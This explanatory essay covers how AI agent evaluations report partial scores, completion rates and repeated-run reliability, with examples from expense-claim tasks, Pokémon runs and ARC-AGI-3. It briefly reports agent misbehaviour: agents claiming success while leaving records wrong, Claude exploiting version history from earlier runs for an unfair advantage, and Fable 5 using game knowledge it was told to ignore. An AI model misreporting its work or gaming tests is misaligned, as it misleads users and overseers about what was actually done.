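# Reporting partial and full task completion by AI agents

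## What it means to finish a task or part of one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps to reach a goal. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents on work such as filing forms, repairing software, playing video games and proving theorems. Most of this work has parts, so an agent can do much of a task without finishing it, and evaluators use two measures of the result. A partial score is credit between 0 and 100% for the part of a task that the agent did. A completion rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, in which the agent met every requirement. The two measures can differ widely. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of long desktop-computer jobs. The best agent tested on it finished 20.6% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8%.

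### An expense claim

Take an employee who comes back from a conference and asks an agent to file her expense claim. The model on its own only takes in and produces data. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory, instructions and information about its environment: here, screenshots of the expense portal, a way to click and type, and access to her mailbox. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, the thing under test is always the model and the harness together. Their own experience bears this out. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, and reached 95% after Anthropic repaired faults in the tasks and the grading and used a less restrictive harness. (Both changes went in together, so the harness need not explain most of the jump.)

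A run is one attempt at the claim. It lasts from the start of the task until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget, which is the limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The test's scope is the part of the job it covers, and a score of 100% refers only to that part. If the test stops at submission, 100% means a correct claim in the portal. The score doesn't measure whether somebody approves the claim, which must happen before the employee gets any money.

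Within the scope, the evaluator sets checkpoints, which are verifiable intermediate results that earn credit. The claim might have ten: the right employee number, the right amounts for flight, hotel and registration, the right expense codes, the right currency, a daily allowance for the right city, all receipts attached, an approver chosen, and the form submitted. *OSWORLD 2.0* contains a claim much like this. In one run, an agent worked on it for 493 steps and submitted the form, but the task was incomplete because the allowance location was wrong and some attachment images were missing, so the agent earned a partial score of 0.76.

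A careful evaluator takes these results from the state the agent leaves behind, not from its closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, in a test environment named Thinkingbox. Across 14 models, in an average of 10.3% of failed runs, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. In another 2.9%, the agent looked up what it needed but never made the change.

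### Two agents and ten tasks

Suppose a test has ten tasks, each with ten checkpoints of equal weight. Agent A finishes five tasks and does nothing on the other five, so its partial score and completion rate are both 50%. Agent B passes nine of the ten checkpoints on every task, so its partial score is 90% and its completion rate is 0%. A report that gives only partial scores will rank B far ahead, while one that gives only completion rates will rank A far ahead, even though both measures are calculated correctly.

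A short identity connects the two numbers. Let *m* be the mean partial score over all tasks, *f* the completion rate, and *a* the mean score on the unfinished tasks only. With *N* tasks, the finished ones number *fN* and contribute 1 each to the total. The unfinished ones number (1 − *f*)*N* and contribute *a* each on average. The total is therefore *fN* + (1 − *f*)*Na*, and dividing by *N* gives

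*m* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

For Agent A this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and for Agent B it is 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The equation has two unknowns on the right, so a reader who knows only *m* cannot recover *f*. Two more invented agents, C and D, have the same partial score as B:

| Agent | Tasks finished | Mean score on unfinished tasks (*a*) | Partial score (*m*) | Completion rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
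| A | 5 of 10 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| D | 5 of 10 | 80% | 90% | 50% |

The partial score sets an upper and a lower bound on the completion rate. Since *a* cannot be negative, the completion rate can never exceed the partial score. The lower bound is weak. If every task has *K* equal checkpoints, each unfinished task loses at least 1/*K*, so 1 − *m* is at least (1 − *f*)/*K*, and *f* is at least 1 − *K*(1 − *m*). Adding checkpoints measures progress more precisely but lowers this bound, which makes the partial score alone a worse guide to completion. With ten checkpoints, a partial score of 95% guarantees that the agent finished at least half the tasks, but with twenty it doesn't guarantee that the agent finished any.

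The identity holds when a finished task scores exactly 100% and every task counts equally in the mean. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent directs one to three simulated robots, defines both measures this way. Its Success Rate is the share of missions in which the agent met the whole objective. Its Goal Completion is the share of required subgoals completed in each mission, averaged across missions. This average can differ from the share of all subgoals completed. If one mission has two subgoals, both completed, and another has eighteen, nine completed, averaging by mission gives 75%, whereas pooling the subgoals gives 11 out of 20, or 55%. *MAGMA-Bench* also fixes the list of subgoals in advance, including those the simulated user mentions only late in the mission, so an agent cannot reduce the number required by stopping early.

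In their results, a small model, Qwen3-4B, finished 72.7% of the short missions (10 to 15 robot actions) after extra training on robot missions, with a Goal Completion of 80.4%. On medium missions (16 to 30 actions), it finished 39.3%, with a Goal Completion of 66.6%. Solving the identity for *a* gives (*m* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), or about 28% for the short missions and 45% for the medium ones. The model did worse on medium missions by both published measures, but it completed a larger share of the subgoals in the medium missions it failed than in the short ones it failed. Neither published measure shows this difference on its own. It may exist only because one missed subgoal is a larger share of a short list.

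### The case for each number

One argument for partial scores is that they can distinguish between weak agents that complete no tasks. Before its extra training, Qwen3-4B finished none of the missions of 46 or more actions in *MAGMA-Bench*. Its completion rate would have been zero whether it wandered aimlessly or stalled at the last subgoal. Its partial score, Goal Completion, was also low, at 2.0 to 3.4%, but it gave a developer something to compare. Anthropic recommends partial credit for a similar reason. A support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies their identity but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

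Checkpoints can also show where an agent fails, if the evaluator publishes the result for each one. Agent B's mean of 90% doesn't show whether B always misses the "submit" checkpoint or misses a different checkpoint on each task. One repair could raise its completion rate from 0% to 100% in the first case, but not in the second.

Partial scores are also less affected by grading errors than full-completion rates are. Suppose each of ten checks independently rejects correct work 1% of the time. An agent that does everything right then averages a partial score of 99%, but only about 90% (0.99^10) of its tasks count as finished. Anthropic found a real grading error on CORE-Bench, where a grader penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

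For the person who wants the claim filed, though, the completion rate is the more natural number, because it estimates how often she will get a filed claim on tasks like those in the test. The partial score depends on decisions she never sees, such as how many checkpoints the evaluator set and how much each one weighs. An evaluator who added ten easy checkpoints to every task, such as opening the mailbox or opening the portal, would raise most agents' partial scores without changing any outcomes or completion rates.

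How much the partial score should count depends on what unfinished work is worth. If each checkpoint is scored 1 when the agent passes it and 0 when it doesn't, the partial score is the average of those results. Completion is their product, which is 1 only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The average suits jobs where each finished part is useful on its own, while the product suits jobs that are useful only when all the parts are done. Li and colleagues grade by the product, so a run passes only if it passes every check, and it gets no partial credit.

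The sum is a fair measure of value when the items are independent. If a company reimburses each of forty receipts separately, entering thirty-six correctly gets those thirty-six reimbursed. The product is a fair measure when the parts have value only together. An unsubmitted claim pays nothing even if every field is correct, although it would score 90% on the ten checkpoints above.

Much real work falls in between. An unsubmitted draft may still save the employee an hour if she knows that she only has to submit it. If she knows only that something is wrong somewhere, she has to check every field, and it might have been quicker to do the claim herself. Unfinished work can also leave her worse off than no work at all, as when an agent submits the claim with the wrong amount, or submits it twice, and she has to undo the mistake. A partial score that counts only the goals achieved would miss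 this damage. Li and colleagues include checks for unwanted changes, so an agent that makes the right update but also alters another customer's record fails the task.

### Success in one run, in at least one, and in all

An agent that files an expense claim correctly today may fail tomorrow on the same receipts, so evaluators repeat runs and can report three success rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^*k* for work in which users need consistency. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) relates these rates to three questions: how the agent typically does in a single attempt, whether retries can rescue the task, and whether success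 is consistently reproducible.

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. Anthropic gives the example of three runs with a 75% chance of success each, where the chance of three successes is about 42%. The chance of at least one is about 98%. The success rate reported for the same agent on the same task can therefore be 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on whether it measures success on every run, on a single run, or on at least one run. Evaluators have to justify assuming independence, since files left over from one run can help or hurt the next. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

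In practice nobody knows *p*, and evaluators estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. With *n* runs of a task and *c* successes, *τ-bench* counts the possible selections of *k* runs. The all-of-*k* estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. The at-least-one estimate is 1 minus the share of selections that contain only failures. Say an agent files the expense claim correctly in 7 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to choose three runs, 35 of which contain only successes and 1 of which contains only failures. The estimates are 29% for all three and 99% for at least one. (Simply cubing 0.7 would give 34%, which errs on the high side on average.)

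With several tasks, the evaluator has to calculate the chance of repeated success for each task first and then average. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on the other. Its mean success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. Cubing that mean would give a rate of about 4% for succeeding three times out of three. Calculated task by task, the rate is 13%, nearly all of it from the easier kind, and the mean doesn't show which kind the agent can be trusted with.

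The Thinkingbox results show the same thing on a larger scale. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs, and in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of them, so there must have been a large group of tasks that it almost never failed. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of single runs. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% every time, so someone who saw only the 89.4% figure might think Qwen was the stronger agent.

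At-least-one success is a reasonable measure when a user can easily identify and discard bad results, as with a program that comes with reliable tests. It is a poor measure for the expense claim, because every failed run may leave a wrong claim in the portal. An evaluator also cannot combine checkpoints passed in different runs into one success. Over three runs, an agent may pass each of the ten checkpoints at least once, entering the right hotel amount in one run and submitting the claim in another, and still never file a correct claim.

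Even pass@1, the single-run success rate, needs to be estimated from more than one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many published works report pass@1 as their only metric, too often from one run, and too rarely give the number of runs.

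## Pokémon: from the first badge to the end of the game

A full game of Pokémon takes an agent days or weeks, so most of the evidence comes from single runs. The game is still a good case because it has obvious checkpoints and a definite end, and viewers of the public streams counted the steps in between. Their counts make it possible to check how well the early part of a long task predicted the rest.

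*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are two nearly identical versions of a role-playing game from 1996. The player guides a young trainer through towns, caves and buildings, catching creatures and sending them into battle against other trainers' creatures. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating the gym's leader. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave where boulders must be pushed onto switches in the floor. After the cave, the player fights four strong trainers known as the Elite Four, one after another, and then the champion. The credits appear once the champion is beaten. When people report that an agent "beat" Red or Blue, they mean that it reached the credits. They don't mean that it caught all 151 species, which some players would call finishing the game.

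Badges are the natural checkpoints, but an agent with all eight still has a cave and five fights ahead of it. The badge count also doesn't show whether the agent has done errands that matter later. To push boulders, for example, the player needs a move named Strength, which the warden of the Safari Zone, a wildlife park, gives in exchange for gold teeth lying on the ground there. An agent can walk through the park without picking up the teeth and win all eight badges before it needs them.

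### Four results and three harnesses

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in *Red*. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) puts that run at 35,000 actions and notes that an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting location. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025 after about 406 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Red* in August 2025 in 6,470 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May 2026. By then other models had finished *Crystal* and *Emerald*, two later games in the series with different maps.

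Going by these numbers alone, GPT-5 finished the whole game with less than a fifth of the actions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent on three badges, and Claude came in a year behind Gemini. But the three models played in different harnesses, and each harness did a different part of the work. Karten and colleagues compared them as they stood in mid-2025:

| Stream | What the model received besides the screenshot | Tools | Memory |
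|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, condition of its creatures | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries kept in files, knowledge base |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, condition of its creatures, money, tile colours | Buttons, a small map that the agent builds itself | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where it could walk | Code execution, tools the agent writes, a pathfinding helper | Notepad, map markers, a record of the map |

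A pathfinder works out the button presses needed to reach a destination, so an agent with one can cross a town without having to tell walls from doorways on the screen. Gemini's early harness also had a helper for boulder puzzles, which was a separate call to the model with prewritten instructions. Boulder puzzles later held up two Claude models in Victory Road, one of them for months. Gemini's developer then removed help step by step, and in about March 2026 Gemini finished Blue with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. Comparing that run with Claude's, Gemini's lead was closer to two months than to a year.

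Claude's harness also changed. Its developer removed hints for reading the graphics and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for storing pictures. Nobody has published a full run of an older Claude model in the newer harness, so the finish can only be credited to Opus 4.7 and its harness together.

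Descriptions of a harness can mislead too. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger Qingze Hu examined nine open-source programs that let language models play Pokémon. Some were described by their developers as using only the screen but also read the player's coordinates from the game's memory and put them in the prompt. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine gave the model nothing but screenshots, and its runs ended after 100 turns because it had no way to store memories.

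### Hours, steps and button presses

The results are in different units that can't be converted into one another. Gemini's 406 hours include all the time the model spent thinking. The three streams freeze the game between actions, so a faster server would have shortened the run without changing any moves. The 406 hours also can't be compared with the 25 hours or so that a person might need, because the game clock keeps running while a person thinks.

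A step, on the Claude stream, is one round in which the model looks at the screen, reasons and acts. How many buttons it presses in that round depends on what the harness allows. For Opus 4.7 the developer permitted longer sequences, including repeated presses of the A button to get through dialogue, which cuts the number of steps even if the agent plays no better. One close follower of the stream suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, although it took fewer steps. (That is a guess, since nobody seems to have published the count of presses.)

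Counting presses would fix this problem, but models also differ in how many presses they send when allowed several. In Hu's harness, which asks for one to five presses at a time, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call. Claude Opus 4.8 never went above three in informal runs, and a small Qwen model pressed a single button 60% of the time. An agent that sends many presses at once thinks less often but can't see their effects until the next screenshot, so fewer steps may mean better planning or just more risk-taking. Karten and colleagues found that the projects had no shared definition of "steps", "actions" or "turns", and they reject direct comparisons between the projects.

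Comparisons within one stream are safer, as long as the harness stays the same, but assigning steps to parts of the game still takes some judgement. Many of Red's checkpoints have no fixed order, and Opus 4.7 often left a cave or building when it ran into trouble, did something elsewhere and came back later. Anyone who charts progress as one smooth line from badge to badge has to decide where those detours belong.

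### Opus 4.5 and the trouble with extrapolation

Claude Opus 4.5 played Pokémon Red on the stream in the winter of 2025–26. It took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building with many floors, and over 29,000 more to get out. The counts below cover about 230,000 steps, up to when it had all eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

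| Part of the run | Steps | Share of 230,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From the start to Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else, including Victory Road so far | about 31,000 | 13% |

When the agent arrived at Silph Co., it had taken 29,000 steps and got through many towns, caves and fights. A viewer who judged this to be half the game would have forecast a total of 58,000 steps, and one who judged it to be a third would have forecast 87,000. To forecast even the 230,000 steps of a run that never finished, a viewer would have had to judge that the agent was no more than an eighth of the way through.

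Updating the forecast along the way wouldn't have helped much. Suppose the viewer predicts that each part will take the average of the parts before it. The forecast for Silph Co. is 29,000 steps, but the agent needs 50,000. The average rises to about 40,000, which becomes the forecast for the Safari Zone, but the agent needs 8,000. The average falls back to 29,000, and then the Cinnabar Mansion takes 112,000. The Safari Zone forecast is five times too high, and the Cinnabar Mansion forecast is almost four times too low. These parts aren't equal units of work, and the first contains much more of the game than the others. But badges aren't equal units either, and a viewer who counted them would have had the same trouble with these buildings.

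People who knew the game well were no better at predicting where the agent would get stuck. Viewers had feared the Safari Zone, which limits the player's steps per visit, but the agent got through it with careful notes and an exhaustive search. It got stuck on things that a child would find easy. Getting through Silph Co. requires a key card that lies on the floor of an out-of-the-way room. Opus 4.5 treated objects on the floor as worthless and often failed to notice them, even though the harness labelled them. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the card, for no reason that viewers could identify. In the Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others, the agent couldn't keep track of which switch did what. It wrote its mistakes into its notes, which misled it again later. By comparison, it took about 1,000 steps to get through Mt. Moon, a cave near the start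 where earlier Claude models had been stuck for long stretches.

The length of each part therefore depended on whether it hit one of the agent's weaknesses, and the steps spent elsewhere were little help in predicting that. An agent's average pace is useful when the remaining work resembles the work already done. Much of the work in Red is alike (walking, talking, fighting), and the agent's pace through those parts was fairly steady. But a few places were different, and two of them, Silph Co. and the Mansion, took about 70% of the 230,000 steps.

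While Opus 4.5 was stuck, viewers repeatedly said the run was hopeless and asked the developer to step in, but the model got past both buildings without help. It also recovered after leaving the gold teeth in the Safari Zone, because its notes recorded where they were and it could go straight back. A scoring rule with a checkpoint for "crossed the Safari Zone" would have given it full credit for the first trip, when it left without the teeth. For weeks at a time, slow progress looked like no progress, and viewers could not tell whether the agent needed another 10,000 steps or would never succeed.

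### Victory Road

Opus 4.5's run has no final result because the developer reset the game for Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it, about two weeks after Opus 4.5 had entered Victory Road. The run's budget was in effect the time until the next model's release. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the agent's time to finish was longer than the time observed, by an unknown amount. Recording the run as a failure would overstate what is known, but leaving it out would make the average finishing time look shorter than it is.

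Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly seven times as fast as Opus 4.5, which had needed between 199,000 and 230,000. Opus 4.6 then stayed there for months. Both agents had all eight badges and neither had finished the game, so they scored the same on badges and on completion. Neither measure reflects the large difference in steps.

Observers disagreed about what was holding Opus 4.6 back. Some thought it couldn't see the switches in the floor. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach, and each further puzzle had more tiles to try. Others who had followed the run closely said the model did notice an odd-looking tile, and at least once wrote down what a switch looked like, but then dismissed the tile as decoration or deleted the note while tidying its memory. On that account, the problem was more with reasoning and memory than with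 vision. If vision is the obstacle, a model with better vision should get through soon, whereas a fault in reasoning might turn up again in any puzzle.

Opus 4.7 could see the switches without using the new enlarging tool. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle before it kept pushing the boulder towards a switch whose position it had already written down. It was also a bit lucky that none of its creatures knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets the boulders. Earlier Claude agents had used Dig when they were stuck and lost their progress. Followers of the stream disagree about whether Dig would have ruined this run, since Opus 4.7 kept good notes and could solve the same puzzle again quickly. After the cave, the Elite Four took only a couple of tries. After losing a close fight against the champion, the agent bought healing items and came back.

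The final fights, the intended climax of the game, went quickly, but Victory Road, the cave before them, had held up two models. An agent that had stopped at the cave's entrance would have looked nearly finished on any list of checkpoints, which was accurate for Opus 4.7 but not for Opus 4.6.

On Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public, people forecast when Claude would finish the game. One participant recalls that the 2025 forecasts were clearly too optimistic, partly because he kept posting news of Claude's progress and his impressions of it. He rates the community's 2026 record as very good. From February on, the forecast pointed mostly to May or June, and Claude finished in May. This is one person's memory, not a scored record. If that memory is accurate, the forecasts may have improved because the question had become easier. In 2025, forecasters had to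 guess how long a series of unknown obstacles would take. By the spring of 2026, one known obstacle remained, and the main uncertainty was when a model that could overcome it would arrive.

### Fable 5 and the first badge

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a time-lapse video of the model playing *FireRed*, a remake of Red, "from start to finish using only raw game screenshots". According to the caption, the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game state. A month earlier, Opus 4.7 still played with the walkable tiles marked for it, so Anthropic was claiming a simpler harness as well as a finished game.

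The evidence that the model finished Pokémon is thin. Hu points out that Anthropic published no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts. One video shows that at least one run succeeded, but it gives no success rate. On the same launch page, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 reached the final act of the card game *Slay the Spire* three times more often than Opus 4.8. This checkpoint falls short of completion because a player can still lose in the final act. The page also gives no base rate, so the increase could be from 1% or from 20%.

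Hu tried to check the FireRed claim by building his own harness, about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the model received a screenshot and its notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns it summarised what had happened, and the harness discarded the older screenshots. The game kept running while the model thought. The model was instructed not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon games and was given some general advice, such as not waiting for more than two turns in a row. On 13 July 2026, Hu ran Fable 5 once on a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, with a budget of 2,000 turns.

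| Checkpoint | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First creature received, first fight won | 72 | $1.58 |
| First errand done (a parcel for Professor Oak) | 278 | $7.24 |
| First creature caught | 313 | $8.34 |
| Arrival in the town with the first gym | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| End of the budget, on the road to the next town | 2,000 | $73.50 |

The turns and cost of the first badge don't give a reliable estimate for the whole game. Multiplying them by eight gives 14,280 turns and about $523, but that leaves out Victory Road and the Elite Four, which come after the eighth badge. It also assumes that each badge takes as much work as the first. The table doesn't support that assumption, because the work is uneven even before the first badge. The agent spent 1,068 of its 1,785 turns, or 60%, between its first catch and its arrival at the gym town, mostly in a single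 forest. Later in the game come Silph Co. and the other places that took Opus 4.5 tens of thousands of steps. The estimate also rests on one run, which Hu warns could have gone much faster or slower.

Other ways of scaling up the same run give very different totals. Hu assumes that a human playthrough takes 25 hours, and his 2,000 turns advanced the game's internal clock by about 19 minutes. From this he expects a complete game to take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars, but his own ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. The 19-minute figure is also puzzling, because the game supposedly ran without a pause for 6 hours and 45 minutes. A third method would use the time that people need for the first gym, which Karten and colleagues measured at an average of 82 minutes in Emerald, about an eighteenth of 25 hours.

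| Method | Turns for the whole game | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the first badge | 14,280 | $523 |
| Average human time to the first gym, borrowed from Emerald | about 32,600 | about $1,200 |
| The game's internal clock | about 158,000 | about $5,800 |

The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, though all are based on the same 2,000 turns. None allows for the agent getting permanently stuck. Hu concludes that finishing the game is "a budget question, not a capability question". Opus 4.5's run partly supports him, since more steps did get it out of Silph Co. and the Mansion. Opus 4.6's run is a counterexample, because months of further steps didn't get it out of Victory Road. Fable 5 is a stronger model and may well avoid getting stuck like this, as Anthropic's video suggests, but a run that ends on the way to the second gym is too short to confirm it.

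The run does provide useful confirmation that Fable 5 can get through the opening of FireRed and past the first gym with only screenshots and notes. Someone outside Anthropic ran it and published the code and logs. Fable 5 read a low-resolution Chinese font, learned that it could jump down ledges but not climb them, and managed its team sensibly. For that part of the game, the model doesn't need the extra help that earlier harnesses supplied.

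It is less clear whether the agent was playing by sight. At turn 78 it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose the creature Charmander, and that it would later have to fetch and deliver an item named Oak's Parcel. The rival chose Charmander on the next turn, and the parcel appeared 141 turns after the note. Fable 5 evidently knew the plot from its training data, which must contain many guides to the game, and used that knowledge despite being instructed to ignore it. Hu then tried the same harness and model on a Chinese version of Crystal. The agent never got past the first road in 763 turns, during which the game restarted from the beginning three times. It understood the rule about ledges but couldn't find the way round them.

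Hu takes this as evidence that how fluently the model plays depends more on its prior knowledge of the game than on how well it reads the screen. One failed run, with restarts and cut short when the money ran out, is weak evidence for that, and the first road in Crystal may be harder to read on the screen. But the run does undermine another of his comparisons. He describes his FireRed result as far better than those on VideoGameBench, a benchmark on which the best models completed 0 to 0.9% of Crystal from raw screenshots. His own agent didn't do noticeably better on Crystal, so the gap he found may come from differences between the games rather than between the models.

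### A game that ends at the first gym

Karten and colleagues set out to make such runs comparable. Their speedrunning track, part of a 2025 competition, has agents play Emerald as fast as possible. Every agent gets the same kind of information: the screen image, plus the species, level and health of its creatures. The game doesn't stop while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning makes the run longer. Each set of button presses the agent sends counts as one action, however many presses it contains.

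The track has 15 equally weighted checkpoints, from Littleroot Town, where the player starts, to a victory over Roxanne, the first of the eight gym leaders. In between, the player has to complete several steps, including finding Professor Birch's laboratory and meeting a rival on Route 103, and has to backtrack a good deal. An agent that reaches Roxanne but loses gets a partial score of 14 out of 15, or 93%. Beating her raises the score to 100%, at which point the agent would have one of the eight badges in the full game.

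The organisers kept the scope short because even this opening can take thousands of steps and millions of tokens, and they wanted teams to be able to try out ideas quickly and at a reasonable cost. They plan to extend the list of checkpoints towards the full game as agents improve. The short scope is sensible for a competition, and they state it openly, but "100% completion" can mislead when it is quoted without that scope. In the organisers' own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 100% of the track, which sounds better than Opus 4.5's unfinished game of Red, even though Opus 4.5 had beaten eight gym leaders and Sonnet 4.5 only one.

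Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached 100%. The table compares some of their times with human times and those of two models in the organisers' harness.

| Player | Time to beat Roxanne (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz (winner) | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | 1:14:43 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys (third) | 1:29:17 |
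| Deepest (fifth) | 2:04:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | about 2:24 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Two agents beat the average human, and neither used a language model to play the game directly. The winner, Heatz, had a language model split the route into subgoals and write a small program for each. It then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improve on them by trial and error. The Hamburg team trained several small networks by trial and error alone and combined them. Both agents completed the track's task, but they had learned only this stretch of the game. Their results are little evidence of how they would do at the second gym, for which the developers would presumably have to train them again. Ranking the agents by actions instead of time also changes the order. Deepest was fifth by time but needed only 649 actions,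 against 1,608 for Heatz, because its language model reasoned longer before each one.

The track has the clearest evidence of how much a harness matters. Models given only the screen and a choice of buttons made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Models in general-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, did better but lost track of where they were in the game. The same kinds of model passed all 15 checkpoints in the organisers' harness, which has a pathfinder, long-term memory, and helpers for battles and for verifying that objectives are complete.

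Karten and colleagues concluded from these results in March 2026 that such a harness was necessary for any progress. Four months later, Fable 5 reached a first badge in Hu's far simpler harness. The two results are compatible, since Fable 5 is a newer model, Hu's harness still supplied notes and summaries, and he used a different game. But they are a reason to include a date with any claim about what a model can't do without help.

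### Where a game ends

Pokémon has credits that everybody accepts as the end, but many games have no agreed ending, so the evaluator has to choose one. Lumine 2, an agent released in December 2026 by a team led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, plays commercial games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. According to a press account, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), it finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, against about 27.3 hours for an average player, and the Mondstadt storyline of *Genshin Impact* in 14.3 hours. These figures come from the developers, and nobody had reproduced them when the article appeared. The developers had also published no success rates or numbers of retries, so each figure describes only a successful run.

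The two results sound alike but cover very different shares of their games. The main story of Cyberpunk 2077 leads from the opening to an ending with credits. VICE's *The Best Way to Start Cyberpunk 2077 in 2026* puts it at 20 or 30 hours at least, with another 15 to 20 for the expansion *Phantom Liberty*. Most people would say that a player who completes the main story has finished the game, even without the expansion or any side jobs. Lumine 2 reportedly finished the expansion too, although it wasn't in the training data. Mondstadt is only the first region of Genshin Impact, an online game, so an agent that completes its storyline has finished an opening chapter. Nobody can finish the whole game in the same sense while the publisher keeps adding regions and chapters.

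Even the same chapter can involve different amounts of play. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the first version of the agent completed the entire five-hour Mondstadt main storyline. Lumine 2 took nearly three times as long on a storyline of the same name. Faisal specifies that the later run began with a fresh account, which may explain the difference, since a new player has to build up their characters before some quests open. The two runs may also have started or ended at different quests. The times alone don't show which explanation is right, so the faster agent may just have had less to do.

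When a game has no ending, evaluators can only report how far an agent got. According to Faisal, Lumine 2 took a character in *World of Warcraft* to level 31 in 21 hours, and a percentage would not describe that progress well.

Evaluators can also remove work from the middle of a game and keep the ending. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an agent that completes the entire main quest line of a game named *Dogwood*, playing for 45 minutes or more with no instruction beyond winning. The agent can win by defeating the Goblin King or by negotiating with him. The benchmark runs skip the fights to save time. The developers justify this by saying that an agent can always win fights by practising on weaker enemies first, and they separately describe a game with the fights switched on. For each model, they report how many attempts ended in a full solution and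 how far through the quests the best attempt got. The best attempt's progress can only rise as a model gets more attempts, so a model that failed ten times may show more quest progress than one that failed twice.

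## ARC-AGI-3: a score built from levels, their order and speed

Runs of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, are easier to compare than Pokémon runs because everyone plays the levels in the same order and the evaluators count actions by a single definition. But the headline score combines how many levels an agent completed, which levels they were and how many actions the agent used to complete them. An agent that finishes every game can score 25%, so the percentage is neither a completion rate nor an ordinary partial score.

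### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, released the benchmark in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but the model has to work out the rules by playing, including what the keys do and what counts as winning.

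Each game has at least six levels, and the public games have between six and ten. The first level is a tutorial easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine what a player learns in earlier ones. An agent has to complete each level to reach the next, so the levels are checkpoints in a fixed order. Only moves that affect the game count as actions. The game doesn't advance between moves, so an agent can reason for a long time without lowering its score.

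### From action counts to a percentage

About ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it from fewest to most actions and uses the upper median as the human baseline. If four or five players completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions.

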